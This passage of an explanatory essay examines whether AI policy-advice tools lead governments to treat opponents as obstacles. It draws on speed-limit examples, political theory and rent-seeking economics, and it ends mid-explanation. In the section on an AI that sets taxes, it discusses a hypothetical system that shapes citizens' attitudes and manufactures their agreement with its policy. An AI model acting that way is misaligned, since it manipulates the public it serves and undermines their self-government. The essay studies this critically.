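# When AI policy advisers treat political opposition as obstruction

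## What it means to treat opposition as obstruction

Governments use artificial intelligence to read letters from the public, search old debates, compare options and draft advice for ministers. One risk is that the software presents people who disagree with a policy as an obstacle to carrying it out. Suppose an official wants to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour and asks an AI tool why people oppose the idea. The tool answers that drivers overestimate the delay, dislike change and have read misleading posts online, and that delivery firms fear for their income. It then suggests publishing the casualty figures, finding a local doctor to speak for the change and briefing the delivery firms early. Every line of this answer might be accurate, but the official still cannot tell from it whether anybody gave a good reason to leave the limit alone or to lower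 it on fewer streets.

An AI policy adviser is any AI tool that helps officials or ministers choose, draft, justify or defend a policy, whether or not it makes a recommendation. Most of the tools in use today do fairly modest work. The British government's in-house AI team has built Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Central government receives around 23 million such responses a year, according to *Building better government*, the team's account of its own work. Other tools from the team search legislation and look for early signs of trouble in large projects. Another, Parlex, searches parliamentary debates so that officials can "build a parliamentary handling strategy", according to *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes tests by England's housing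 ministry of software that groups and summarises comments on councils' local plans for housing and land. American agencies have for years used AI to analyse the thousands of comments that some proposed rules attract, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese told a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates launched an AI adviser to its Cabinet, with the aim of making decisions faster and more accurate, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026).

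The people who build such tools see them as strengthening the public's voice. Padfield (2025), a member of the British team, wrote in *Why the policy profession must embrace AI* that officials who can read consultation responses quickly will be better able to find improvements to a policy. This argument has merit. An official with five thousand letters and a week to read them will not get through them all, and objections that go unread cannot change the policy. But much depends on the form in which objections reach the official, and there are several kinds of objection.

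### Four grounds of opposition

People oppose a policy because they dispute the facts behind it, hold different values, have material interests at stake, or distrust the process or the person deciding. Most real objections combine more than one of these reasons. For example, a florist writes to her council about the new limit: "This blanket rule won't save anyone, it'll cost me an hour of deliveries a day, and nobody asked us."

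- Her claim that the rule will save nobody is a dispute about facts, which casualty data could in principle settle, though she may cling to it harder because the rule costs her money.
- The word "blanket" expresses a value, that government should restrict people only where it can show a danger, and it also contains a guess about how many streets are dangerous.
- The lost hour is a material interest, but it is a forecast too, and behind it sits a view about who ought to pay for other people's safety.
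- "Nobody asked us" is distrust of the process, although she might have minded the process less if the council had decided in her favour.

The distinction matters in practice because each ground for opposition calls for a different reply. Evidence can resolve a dispute about facts. An exemption or some money may satisfy an interest, and a new hearing may address distrust. None of these resolves a conflict of values, so somebody has to choose and then defend the choice to the people who lost.

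People can easily answer one objection and believe they have answered another. In 2021 the Welsh Government consulted on making 20 miles per hour the default limit on most lit, built-up roads. In *Critique of the 20mph opposition petition*, campaigners for the change argued that a petition was leading people to oppose "a fictitious plan", since the government did not intend to lower the limit on every road. That was a fair correction of a factual mistake. Other opponents had asked the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, to let local authorities set speed limits and choose 20 only where necessary. Their objection was about who should decide and who should carry the burden of proof. In its published summary of the consultation, *Proposal to reduce speed limit to 20mph on residential streets*, the Welsh Government replied that these were "the perceptions of the petitioners" and that in reality there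 could be exceptions. Exceptions meet part of the demand, but they leave in place the default that the petitioners objected to.

### Terms

A value disagreement is a dispute that would remain if both sides agreed on all the facts, because they rank goals or rights differently. One way to test for it is to imagine that the florist and the council accept the same casualty forecast and journey times, and ask what they would still disagree about. People never agree on all the facts, so in practice the label is a judgement about which part of a dispute would remain if they did.

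An adviser who treats opposition as obstruction sees it only as a burden or delay to be overcome, not as a reason that might change the decision. The word describes how the adviser regards an objection, so one adviser may treat a florist's letter objecting to a policy as a reason to reconsider, while another treats the same letter as an obstruction.

Rent-seeking, a term from economics, means spending effort to win or keep income through political favour instead of producing something of value. A haulage firm that lobbies for an exemption its competitors will not get is rent-seeking. The florist has a material interest, but she only wants to go on working as she did, which is not a request for a favour. Supporters of a policy can seek rents too. For example, a maker of speed cameras has good reason to support a lower speed limit. An official who asks an AI tool only why people oppose the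 plan will not find out about supporters who are seeking rents.

Technocracy is rule by experts, or the belief that political questions have technically correct answers. Depoliticisation means presenting a choice between values as a technical matter. The two often occur together, but a minister with little respect for experts can still depoliticise a decision by saying that the model's results left no alternative.

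### Five steps from objection to obstacle

Advisers can come to treat an objection as an obstacle at five steps: taking the goal as given, scoring options on one measure, sorting and summarising objections, explaining why people object, and advising how to overcome their objections. Officials and consultants have long done all of this on paper, but a chatbot can take all five steps in a single answer, and the official may not notice where one step ends and the next begins.

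An official who asks how to introduce a 20 mph limit has already decided to introduce one. Taking the goal as given is an old habit. Filgueiras, in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2025), traces the academic study of policy back to Harold Lasswell, who treated public policy as problem-solving, or matching known problems to workable solutions. Someone who denies that the problem is a problem, or thinks another one is more urgent, has no obvious place in that scheme. A more powerful tool cannot supply the missing argument for the goal either. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that there is "no established science telling us what goal function to optimize for", meaning the formula a system uses to rank outcomes.

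Still, advisers often have good reason to accept the goal. Governments win elections on their programmes, and civil servants who reopened every manifesto promise would be overstepping their role. The Welsh limit was a commitment in the government's programme, and 45 of 53 members of the Senedd had supported the start of the reform in a 2020 vote, so an adviser could reasonably work from that mandate. The advice does harm when it doesn't say that it takes the goal as given, and a minister therefore mistakes an objection to the goal for a complaint about delivery.

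Scoring options on one measure can make an objection count only as an obstacle. Suppose a tool estimates that a lower speed limit would bring £10 million a year in avoided injuries and cost £6 million a year in lost driving time. (The figures are made up.) The plan scores plus £4 million. Some people object that councils, not the national government, should set speed limits. Their reason changes neither figure, so it has no effect on the score. But if they delay the plan by a year, the country forgoes £4 million, and the objection now counts as a loss of that size. This can happen without anyone in the office thinking ill of the objectors.

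Pournaras and colleagues call a one-dimensional goal for a society a gross over-simplification, and they warn that a data-driven approach can neglect qualities that people care about but cannot easily measure, such as freedom and trust. A single measure does make trade-offs more visible. An official who refuses to put a price on drivers' time still decides how much of it to take up, but the decision is harder to see. This is a good reason to use a single measure for goods that people are willing to trade. It is a much less persuasive reason when people disagree about who has the right to decide, because a claim to that right is not a quantity to be traded against others.

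**Sorting and summarising objections.** The Welsh consultation form gave opponents of the lower limit a list of ten possible reasons and asked which they agreed with. The list included longer journeys, congestion, pollution, weak enforcement and "Would annoy drivers". All ten were predictions about what would happen, and none covered freedom, consent, proportion or the proper powers of local councils. Respondents could raise those objections in an open question at the end. The research company that analysed the responses coded those answers too, but the results went into a separate document of tables. People designed this form and analysed the responses, but the same problem can arise when software assigns responses to a list of themes. An objection that has no heading on the list can end up under the nearest one, so that "the council should decide" becomes "concerns about implementation".

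Someone also has to choose how the software processes texts. Officials might paste responses into a chat window one at a time, run a whole archive through a commercial model, or use a statistical method to roughly map texts that no one has time to read. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents work by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge, who regard this choice as a governance decision that shapes the evidence a government will act on. Leaving it to the technical staff would be a mistake.

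Officials can also misuse sorting deliberately. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had ChatGPT judge in fewer than 120 characters whether humanities grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to end. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group, told the panel covered by Government Executive that officials could just as easily ignore every public comment that mentions race or gender. He was voicing a fear and did not report that any agency had done this.

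Explaining where a belief came from does not answer it. The summary of the Welsh consultation drew on group discussions with residents of areas that already had the lower limit. The researchers labelled one group of opponents "rejectors", and the summary attributed opponents' concerns to "perception, personal experience, and anecdote". That may be accurate, but supporters in the same discussions were also describing what they had seen and heard from the pavement, and the summary presents their remarks as positives they "had noticed". An official who reads both passages will think that supporters had evidence while opponents had only feelings.

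Knowing why people object is still useful, but how useful depends on the kind of reason. Le Conte observes in *The dark lessons of AI* that a good whip, the party manager who keeps members of parliament in line, can say why a particular member is likely to rebel on a bill. If the member thinks the bill is unjust to tenants, the minister can consider whether it is. If the whip can say only that the member has a small majority and many landlords in the constituency, the minister learns about the member but not about the bill. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance treats motives as something to work around when it advises readers, in *What is stakeholder engagement?*, that understanding people's "motives and agendas" helps to address "potential barriers to change".

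By the time an adviser recommends how to overcome opponents, the advice usually identifies who objects but no longer says why. *Stakeholder Engagement Plan*, a ready-made prompt for project teams that draws on British public-sector guidance, has the user tell a chatbot to write a strategy that "secures support and minimizes resistance among all interested parties". The chatbot is to sort people by influence and interest, then draft key messages for each group. Influence and interest predict how much trouble a group could cause, not whether it is right, so a few powerless people with an excellent argument are classed as people to keep informed. But the prompt also asks for listening, a way to gather and use feedback, and approaches that adapt as people's needs change, so a conscientious team could use it well.

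The prompt's emphasis fits how governments divide up the work. Government Project Delivery's *Stakeholder engagement*, a guide for British officials, makes the manager of a project or programme accountable for the engagement plan too, so the person collecting objections is often the one who has to deliver in spite of them. One prompt in Australian Treasury's *Prompting tips* (2025), from its evaluation unit, asks whose expertise and perspectives "are essential to generate valid results", which treats the stakeholder as someone who knows something the official needs. The comparison is a little unfair to the British prompt, because the Australian prompts are for evaluating a programme, not getting one adopted, and they also ask whose support would be necessary. But it shows that a few words in a prompt can determine whether the official looks for knowledge or compliance.

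Persuasion is a legitimate part of government. A minister who has weighed an objection and rejected it should explain why and try to win people round. But preparing a plan to persuade opponents before anyone has weighed their objections treats opposition as obstruction.

### Two errors

An adviser can dismiss principled dissent. It can also dignify self-interest, or plain factual error, by presenting it as principle.

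Brushing objections aside has also done harm in cases that did not involve AI. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes the Ministry of Justice's 2014 reform of probation, the supervision of offenders in the community. The ministry gave low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and paid them by results, without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. Figures on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a single company, so the ministry was paying for a result it could not properly measure. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million. The staff's objection was more practical than moral, so the case is an imperfect example of dissent on principle, but it is a very good example of how objections come to be dismissed. Much of the staff's work was going to private firms, so an official could plausibly,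 but wrongly, have put their protest down to self-interest.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat every objection as a sincere perspective. If a haulage association spent heavily on a campaign against the 20 mph limit and wrote all its leaflets in the language of liberty, a tool trained to respect every perspective might list "freedom of movement" as a value that many respondents hold and not mention the association's costs. The tool might also report a factual claim as one side's outlook. For example, the campaigners' critique of the petition rejects as simply untrue the claim that no research shows a 20 mph limit would reduce casualties in Wales. Anyone can check that claim against the research, and reporting it as an outlook would spare the people who make it a test they ought to face. It also wouldn't help the florist, whose sincere complaint about the process would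 appear in the same paragraph.

It is easy to reduce either error by making the other worse. A tool that labelled every objection a matter of principle would never insult a sincere opponent, but lobbyists could exploit it. If the tool instead looked for a financial motive behind every letter, it would catch the lobbyists and wrongly accuse sincere opponents. Evidence about AI policy advisers therefore has to cover both errors, because a low rate of one means little until the rate of the other is known.

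## Arguments from political theory about experts and disagreement

Political theorists give two main reasons why a government should not dismiss its opponents. Doing so may be unjust, because it denies people a say they are owed, and it may lose information, because opponents sometimes know things the government doesn't. If a tool recorded the florist's objections to the 20 mph limit perfectly but then helped the council ignore them, the council would lose no information but might still treat her unjustly. Another tool could describe her courteously but put her complaint under the wrong heading, so that the council never learned what she meant.

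### Technical questions and practical questions

In *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1968) distinguished technical questions from practical ones. Technical questions are about which means will best achieve a given goal. Practical questions, in his sense, are about which norms people should accept for their life together, and people can support or reject a norm for good reasons. For example, how many injuries a lower speed limit would prevent is a technical question, but whether the state may slow down a careful driver on an empty road for the sake of others is a practical one.

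Habermas used the distinction in an argument about the rich capitalist countries of his time, which runs roughly like this:

1. Governments have come to see their job as keeping the economy stable and growing.
2. Once that goal is fixed, the tasks left for politics are technical.
3. Nobody needs a public debate to solve a technical problem.
4. A public debate could, however, call into question the arrangements that make the problems look technical in the first place.
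5. Government of this kind therefore needs a public that stays out of politics, and faith in science and technology gives people a reason to accept that role.

The fourth step helps explain why an official might hear a good objection as an interruption. Asking why growth should come first does not help an official who has to deliver growth, because the question does not propose a better way to get it.

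The first premise is the weakest. Habermas was describing welfare states that, in his view, secured loyalty by providing income and leisure. Governments also fight elections over abortion, immigration and war, which few voters regard as technical problems. But the distinction between the two kinds of question is useful even to someone who rejects his account of capitalism.

Habermas also opposed decisionism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, decisionists think that values are subjective and that no argument could change them, so leaders can only choose between them or add them up. Technocrats go on to name certain "objective necessities", such as growth and national security, and ask experts how to secure them. Neither view gives public argument a role. In a 1963 article, Habermas described a third model. *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy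 and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager 2007) summarises it as one in which science and politics work together without either ranking above the other.

An AI adviser could err by presenting the minister's goal as a necessity. It could also err in the opposite direction, by listing everyone's values as fixed facts about them and never asking whether their reasons are good. The second mistake looks respectful, but it would leave a haulage firm's appeal to liberty unexamined.

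Some critics think Habermas separated technical from practical questions too neatly. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objected that he implicitly treats technology as politically neutral. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, attributes the problem to a confusion between technology and technical rationality, and thinks the rest of the theory survives once the two are separated. Feenberg's objection matters for software. A traffic model, for example, needs a figure for how many minutes of delay are worth one broken leg. Choosing that figure is a practical question, even if an analyst enters it as a parameter.

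### Why dismissing opponents can be unjust

In *Political Liberalism*, published in 1993, the American philosopher John Rawls asked why people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree. He called the causes the burdens of judgment and listed six:

- The evidence is often complex and points in different directions.
- People who agree about which considerations matter may give them different weights.
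- Moral and political concepts are vague, so there are hard cases.
- The whole course of a person's life affects how they read evidence and rank values, and lives differ.
- There are often considerations of different kinds on both sides, and no obvious way to add them together.
- No society has room for every value, so it has to choose some at the expense of others.

If these causes are at work, people in a free society will keep disagreeing even if none of them is stupid or selfish. Someone's disagreement is then poor evidence that they are biased. Rawls added that the state coerces people and that its power belongs to all citizens jointly, so those who use it owe the others reasons that they could reasonably accept. He concluded that it is unreasonable to use that power to impose one complete view of how to live.

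Rawls accepted that prejudice, self-interest and wilfulness play a part in political disagreement. In his 1989 essay *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, he proposed as a rule of discussion that people should not readily accuse one another of self-interest, bias or delusion. The word "readily" leaves room for accusations supported by evidence. An AI adviser could follow this rule by reporting that a haulage association had paid for a campaign, if the accounts showed it, but not inferring a selfish motive merely because somebody objected.

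The protection extends only to reasonable people, by which Rawls meant those willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. Somebody has to decide who qualifies, and an official who is tired of a campaign group will be tempted to decide that the group doesn't. Rawls was also thinking mainly of disagreements between religions and moral philosophies. He hoped people divided by these could still agree on the basic principles of a just society.

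Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thought this hope too optimistic, because people disagree just as deeply about justice. His *Law and Disagreement* (1999) begins with two facts that he calls the circumstances of politics. People who live together need a common course of action on many matters, and they disagree about what it should be. Any test of who is right will also be disputed, so they need a way to decide that does not assume the answer. Majority voting meets this need and gives each person's opinion equal weight. Waldron concluded that a law passed this way deserves some respect even from people who think it unjust.

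This argument supports governments as well as their opponents. People who lose a vote on speed limits are entitled to a hearing and a ballot but not to a veto, and a minister who goes ahead after winning does not wrong them. But she may not treat them as having failed to understand when they understood and voted the other way. Waldron's defence of majorities is less reassuring for a group that loses every time. It also concerns legislatures, while AI advisers do much of their work in offices, before anybody votes. If an adviser filters out an objection at that stage, the elected members never weigh it, and their equal votes don't help the people who raised it.

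### What governments fail to learn

The case from lost information owes most to Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley. Their 1973 article *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* contrasts "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, with "wicked" ones, such as street crime. To define a social problem, a planner has to explain the gap between how things are and how they ought to be, and many explanations will fit. Street crime might come from too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation implies a different remedy. People choose between explanations partly according to their values and the remedy they already prefer. So the planner cannot define the problem neutrally and then consult people about solutions, because they disagree about the definition itself.

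A shopkeeper might write to the council that the danger on her street comes from a blind junction, which the council should rebuild. She is offering a rival diagnosis, but an adviser working on the 20 mph plan might record her as an opponent with concerns about road layout. If she is right, the council could prevent more injuries by listening to her than by persuading her to support the plan. Rittel and Webber also pointed out that planners can't experiment freely, because every attempt has consequences that nobody can undo. That makes it more valuable to hear a rival diagnosis before acting.

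Vermaas argues in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* that better administrative methods cannot resolve wicked problems, because the underlying planning dilemmas come from how institutions are set up. The paper suggests treating opposition in society as an opportunity to learn. Pournaras and colleagues add that deliberation can produce solutions nobody had beforehand, as well as collect what people already know. If so, even a perfect summary of five thousand letters would miss the solutions the writers might have found if they had been able to answer one another.

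The idea of a wicked problem is easy to abuse. An adviser who treats every dispute as a disagreement about how to define the problem helps anyone who profits from delay. For decades manufacturers disputed the harm done by lead in petrol, and an official in the 1960s could have called the dispute a wicked problem and waited, even though evidence could settle it and eventually did.

James Ferguson, an American anthropologist, described how an institution can come to overlook politics without anyone intending it. His book *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) is about a rural development project that the World Bank and Canada supported from 1975 to 1984 in Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. Most rural household income in Lesotho came from men working in South Africa, many of them in the mines, but a World Bank report portrayed the people of Lesotho as subsistence farmers whom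 the modern economy had barely touched.

Ferguson argues that a development agency offers technical help through the government, so it needs a country whose problems technical help can solve. Such help can improve bad roads and poor livestock, but it can't change South African labour law or resolve the Lesotho government's conflict with its opponents. Reports that focused on political problems like these would give the agency nothing to do, so the reports that led to projects left them out.

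The planners wanted farmers to sell more cattle and attributed their reluctance to tradition. Ferguson found that the reluctance made sense. Men working away in the mines put their wages into cattle because their families could claim cash for daily needs much more easily than they could claim a cow, and because a herd kept a place for the men in the village when they retired. This suited men better than their wives, so husbands and wives disagreed about it. When the project fenced off land for improved grazing, people cut the fences. An adviser who recorded the fence-cutting as "cultural resistance" would have missed both the reasons for keeping cattle and the disagreement within households.

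The project largely failed as farming policy, but it brought roads and government offices into a mountain region where the government had many opponents. Ferguson regarded this growth of state power as the project's main effect. That part of his argument is about justice and is harder to establish than his account of the cattle, because it rests on one project and on his interpretation of who benefited from the failure.

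The argument that ignoring people loses information gives a reason to listen to them only while they have something to teach. Suppose the council has fully understood the florist, checked her figures and taken her lost hour into account. She has no more information to give, so on this argument the council could stop listening to her. Rawls and Waldron would say that it still owes her a justification and a vote.

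### Keeping conflict peaceful

The British political theorist Bernard Crick was concerned mainly with what happens to a society whose government cannot tolerate opposition. In his 1962 book *In Defence of Politics*, he started from the observation that any developed society contains groups with different interests and moral outlooks. A ruler can make them act as one only by force. Politics is the alternative, in which the ruler conciliates the groups by giving each a share of power in proportion to its importance to the welfare and survival of the whole. A messy compromise may therefore be a success, even if an expert could have designed something neater. Crick defended politics against technology in particular, by which he meant the habit of treating society as an engineering project with an agreed purpose. He liked Aristotle's complaint that Plato, by wanting too much unity, had reduced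 harmony to unison.

Crick's formula gives groups a share of power in proportion to their importance, which favours those that can cause trouble. The minister will meet a haulage association that can stop deliveries, but not the florist. The chatbot prompt that sorts stakeholders by influence and interest follows much the same principle. Crick's formula therefore offers little support to anyone who wants to protect an opponent with a good argument and no power.

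The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe took a harsher view of conflict in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and *On the Political* (2005). She argued that people form political identities by contrast with others, and that some of the resulting conflicts have no rational solution. Every consensus leaves somebody out, and if the established parties present it as simple good sense, those left out will turn to movements that regard their rivals as enemies to destroy. She concluded that democracies should turn enemies into adversaries, opponents who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She reserved that status for people who accept the principles of liberty and equality, even if they interpret them differently.

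Mouffe criticized Rawls and Habermas, among others, because both hoped for agreement through reason. Her argument also applies to AI designed to find common ground in group discussions, since a statement that everyone can sign may conceal what they disagree about. But the claim that exclusion breeds extremism is a prediction about how voters behave. It might hold in only some countries, and testing it requires evidence about voters.

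### An AI that sets taxes

These writers were writing about officials and planners. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, raised a similar worry about AI. They took from the German sociologist Max Weber the idea of instrumental rationality, the search for the most calculable and efficient means to a given end, and asked what would happen if a government had a machine that was very good at it.

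In their thought experiment, a country has reached a broad consensus that it should reduce economic inequality. (They call this highly unlikely.) Its officials then make three choices:

- They define the system's goal function, which might combine several measures of inequality in income and wealth, such as the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.
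- They decide what the system may change, such as what the state taxes, at what rates, and with which exemptions and credits.
- They decide which data it can use. It needs detailed records of income and wealth, and of how individuals and groups change their behaviour when taxes change.

The system learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. It tries different taxes on the real population, observes how people respond, keeps those that reduce inequality and continues adjusting as the economy changes. Mökander and Schroeder describe a similar system that Zheng and colleagues have already built, the AI Economist, in which simulated taxpayers and a simulated government learn together. It found tax policies that produced higher social welfare than standard baselines.

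Mökander and Schroeder find three tensions in their imagined system that arise when it works as intended. It excludes competing values because it gives no weight to anything outside its goal function and constraints. It overrides people's sense of what they owe one another because it treats taxpayers as sources of revenue, when many of them think of tax as a contribution to a common life. It also undermines the idea that people determine their own lives, because it learns how they respond and uses that knowledge to shape their attitudes. Better engineering would not help, since a more capable system would do all of this more effectively. Mökander and Schroeder also argue that demands for fair and transparent AI may intensify the tensions, because those demands rest on the same faith in calculation.

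The third tension creates another problem for the experiment, in which the system was legitimate at first because citizens had agreed on its goal. If the system then shapes their preferences to suit the policy, it has partly produced their later agreement, so that agreement can't justify keeping it running.

Such a system also cannot tell principled dissent from self-interest. A farmer might think it wrong to tax inherited land heavily, because three generations of his family made the farm what it is, and so give the land to his children early. A financier who simply wants to keep her money might do the same with her shares. The system's data shows that both transfers reduced tax revenue but not why they were made, so it learns to prevent both. Its goal of reducing inequality gives it no reason to distinguish between them.

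Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues against the idea that AI can find "apolitical" solutions to social problems. To optimise anything, people must first settle what counts as an improvement and which means are acceptable. On social questions they disagree about both, and settling those disagreements is a political task. Expecting AI to produce agreement is therefore circular, because it cannot start optimising until people have agreed.

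The difficulty depends on the task. Rehak's easiest case is software that predicts when a machine will break down, where hardly anyone disputes the goal or the method. Helping pupils learn is harder because, although everyone may want it, the software might have to track children's behaviour and friendships. A request for "better" political decisions is the hardest case because it leaves open what "better" means. Rehak observes that if an AI calculated that the ideal city had no cars, people would immediately ask how it had weighed drivers against cyclists, and would resume their original argument.

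Rehak has a low opinion of what language models can do, but the charge of circularity doesn't depend on it. A much more capable system might suggest a goal that nobody had thought of, but people would still have to decide whether to accept it. A government can more fairly reply that it won an election on the goal, but manifestos rarely specify how much weight the goal should get against others. Welsh politicians, for example, had a mandate for a lower speed limit, but nobody had asked voters how many minutes of delay they would accept to prevent a broken leg.

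### The case for experts

The boldest modern defence of expert rule comes from the American philosopher Jason Brennan. In *Against Democracy*, published in 2016, he argued for taking seriously epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. His argument goes as follows:

1. Governments impose political decisions by force, and those decisions can ruin lives.
2. People have a right that anyone who makes such decisions should do so competently and in good faith. A jury that ignores the evidence wrongs the defendant, and an electorate that ignores it wrongs everyone it governs.
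3. Most voters know little about politics and reason badly about what they do know. (The economist Bryan Caplan has made a similar case about voters' beliefs on the economy.)
4. So if some form of epistocracy would make better decisions in practice, people should prefer it to democracy.

Brennan thus reverses the charge of injustice. If badly informed drivers block a lower speed limit and a car then hits a child, the drivers have had their say, but the child has a complaint too. A theory based only on respect for objectors has trouble accounting for that complaint.

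One of the systems he considered seems well suited to AI. Everyone votes, gives some personal details and takes a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate what the same public would have chosen if everyone had got full marks, and the government carries out that choice.

David Estlund's earlier book *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives the best-known reply to expert rule, which is that knowing better does not give anyone the right to command. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that does not entitle her to lock his fridge. Brennan answers that he claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that experts have a right to rule. Estlund also warns that the people who qualify as knowledgeable may share hidden biases, for example because they are richer than average, and so miss things others would have noticed. Brennan replies that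 uninformed votes do poor people little good anyway, though how far that is true is an empirical question.

The statistical version has a different weakness. Testing whether people know the casualty figures cannot show who is right about safety and liberty. The estimate compares informed and uninformed people who are otherwise alike, and attributes the remaining difference in their votes to knowledge. But people who follow politics closely may also differ in their values, in ways that no survey has recorded, and the calculation would then count a difference in values as a correction of error.

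Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, raise a more basic doubt about any such estimate, arguing that a people has no collective will apart from the procedure used to discover it. Polls, algorithms and language models all produce representations of what people want. These can be more or less reasonable, but each depends on choices about whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Revel and Pénigaud would use the results to guide public debate, but they warn against treating them as binding or using AI to justify political outcomes after the fact.

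Defenders of automation also argue from consistency. Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that officials with discretion have arbitrary power over the people they deal with. A machine that applies the rules equally to everyone removes that power, so people should support it for the same reasons they support the rule of law. Mökander and Schroeder accept this but point out that uneven enforcement has always softened the law. For example, a police officer may overlook a driver doing 23 in a 20 zone, but a camera will not. People might discover that they never wanted their own laws applied to the letter, which could be useful for a legislature to know.

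There is some evidence that expert influence improves policy by certain standards. Sager surveyed the Swiss cantons about their policies to prevent alcohol abuse. Cantons where administrators dominated had broader and more adequate policies on paper, while those where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more services. Cantons with a dominant administration that had close ties to scientists did best overall. But these measures assume that prevention is the right goal, so a canton would score badly if its voters wanted the state to leave drinkers alone and got their wish.

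The most persuasive argument for AI in policy appears in Mökander and Schroeder's own article. A government that wants a machine to optimise something has to write down the goal. A minister relying on a hunch can call her tax plan fair without saying what she would give up for fairness, but a published formula gives her opponents something specific to challenge. They could propose that the system should improve the position of the worst off instead of narrowing every gap, or that it should equalise opportunities instead of wealth, and everyone could see how the choice would change the policy. Mökander and Schroeder say the public can understand the principles even though it may never understand how the system works.

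For this to work, somebody has to publish the formula, and people have to be able to express the values they care about within it. Some values are harder to express this way than others. Mökander and Schroeder note that it is easier to keep good records of how much money people have than of what they do with it, so a government may end up pursuing the kind of equality it has the data to measure. It also matters who writes the formula. The Ash Center's *How AI Fails Us* warns that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate decisions in an "engineering elite", whose members may know much less about tax or farmers than the experts Brennan had in mind.

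A bigger obstacle to applying the argument to the AI policy advisers now in use is that most of them do not optimise a stated goal. A chatbot that drafts a briefing on speed limits contains no formula for the good of society that a citizen could read and dispute. Its assumptions come from the official's question, the list of themes somebody gave it and its training. The official could ask it to set out the goals its advice assumes and the objections to them, and could publish the answer, but the technology does not require her to. Governments can therefore get advice as narrow as if it pursued a single goal, without the openness that stating the goal was supposed to bring.

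### What theory cannot settle

These arguments cannot show how actual AI tools behave. Nobody has built Mökander and Schroeder's tax machine for a real country, and Ferguson's planners wrote their reports without AI. A language model trained on a vast amount of political argument might state an opponent's case more fairly than a busy official who has heard it many times. It might also reduce the case to a claim about the opponent's motive, or omit it because few people made it, and the theorists' arguments are consistent with either outcome.

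Researchers could use the theorists' arguments to design tests of AI tools. They could give a tool a letter that rejects a policy's goal and check whether the summary preserves that rejection. They could include a rival diagnosis, such as the shopkeeper's blind junction, and check whether the summary mentions it. They could also attribute the same objection first to a florist and then to a haulage firm, and compare the motives the tool attributes to each. Letters containing false claims or disguised requests for favours would be needed to check for the opposite error, treating illegitimate objections as legitimate.

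## Economic theory and surveys on self-interested or mistaken opposition

Some opponents of a policy want the government to protect their income at other people's expense, and some have the facts wrong. An adviser who never considered either possibility would serve ministers badly. Economists have studied for sixty years how people make money out of politics, and they have also compared the public's beliefs about the economy with their own. This work gives good reasons to suspect self-interest or error, but it is better at predicting which groups will campaign than at showing why a particular person objects.

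### Spending money to win favours

In the 1950s economists began to measure what monopolies and tariffs cost society, and their estimates were surprisingly small. Arnold Harberger put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 per cent of national product. He counted only the harm done when high prices led people to buy less. Economists regarded the extra money that the remaining customers paid the monopolist as a transfer, which makes one person poorer and another richer but leaves the total unchanged.

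The American economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that such transfers are expensive because people spend money to get them. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, later illustrated this with a firm that would make a profit of $100 if its competitors disappeared and could get rid of them by spending $99. If it does so, its accounts show a profit of only $1, and an economist who studies them will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters. But the firm has spent $99 on winning a privilege, and customers have got nothing for it. Tullock was most interested in firms that win their privilege from the government, for example by lobbying for a tariff.

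He compared this to theft. Stealing $100 only moves the money, but thieves also spend time and money on stealing, and their victims spend more on preventing it. Customers who campaign against a tariff are like the victims. An adviser therefore cannot identify rent-seekers by the size of a campaign, since people resisting a privilege may spend as much as those seeking it.

Rent-seeking got its name from another American economist, Anne Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, published in 1974. Krueger studied countries that limited imports by licence. A licence was valuable because its holder could buy goods at the world price and sell them at a much higher price at home. How firms competed for licences depended on how officials handed them out:

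- If officials gave them out in proportion to the size of each factory, firms built capacity they did not need.
- If officials divided them among everyone who applied, too many importers entered the trade, each too small to be efficient.
- If officials used their own judgement, businesspeople travelled to the capital, paid bribes or hired officials' relatives.

In Krueger's model, if people compete freely for import licences and the farm wage stays the same, an economist can estimate the waste from that competition by valuing the licences, without counting the bribes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farm workers earn £10 a day and it takes 100 people to distribute the imports that the government allows. Because imports are scarce, the distributors earn £1,500 a day between them, or £15 each. Other people leave the farms to try for a licence until the average income, including that of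 people who fail to get one, falls to £10. That happens when there are 150 people in the trade. The country imports no more than before, but it loses the work of 50 farmers, worth £500 a day. The licences are also worth £500 a day, because the distributors earn £1,500 for work that would otherwise cost £1,000.

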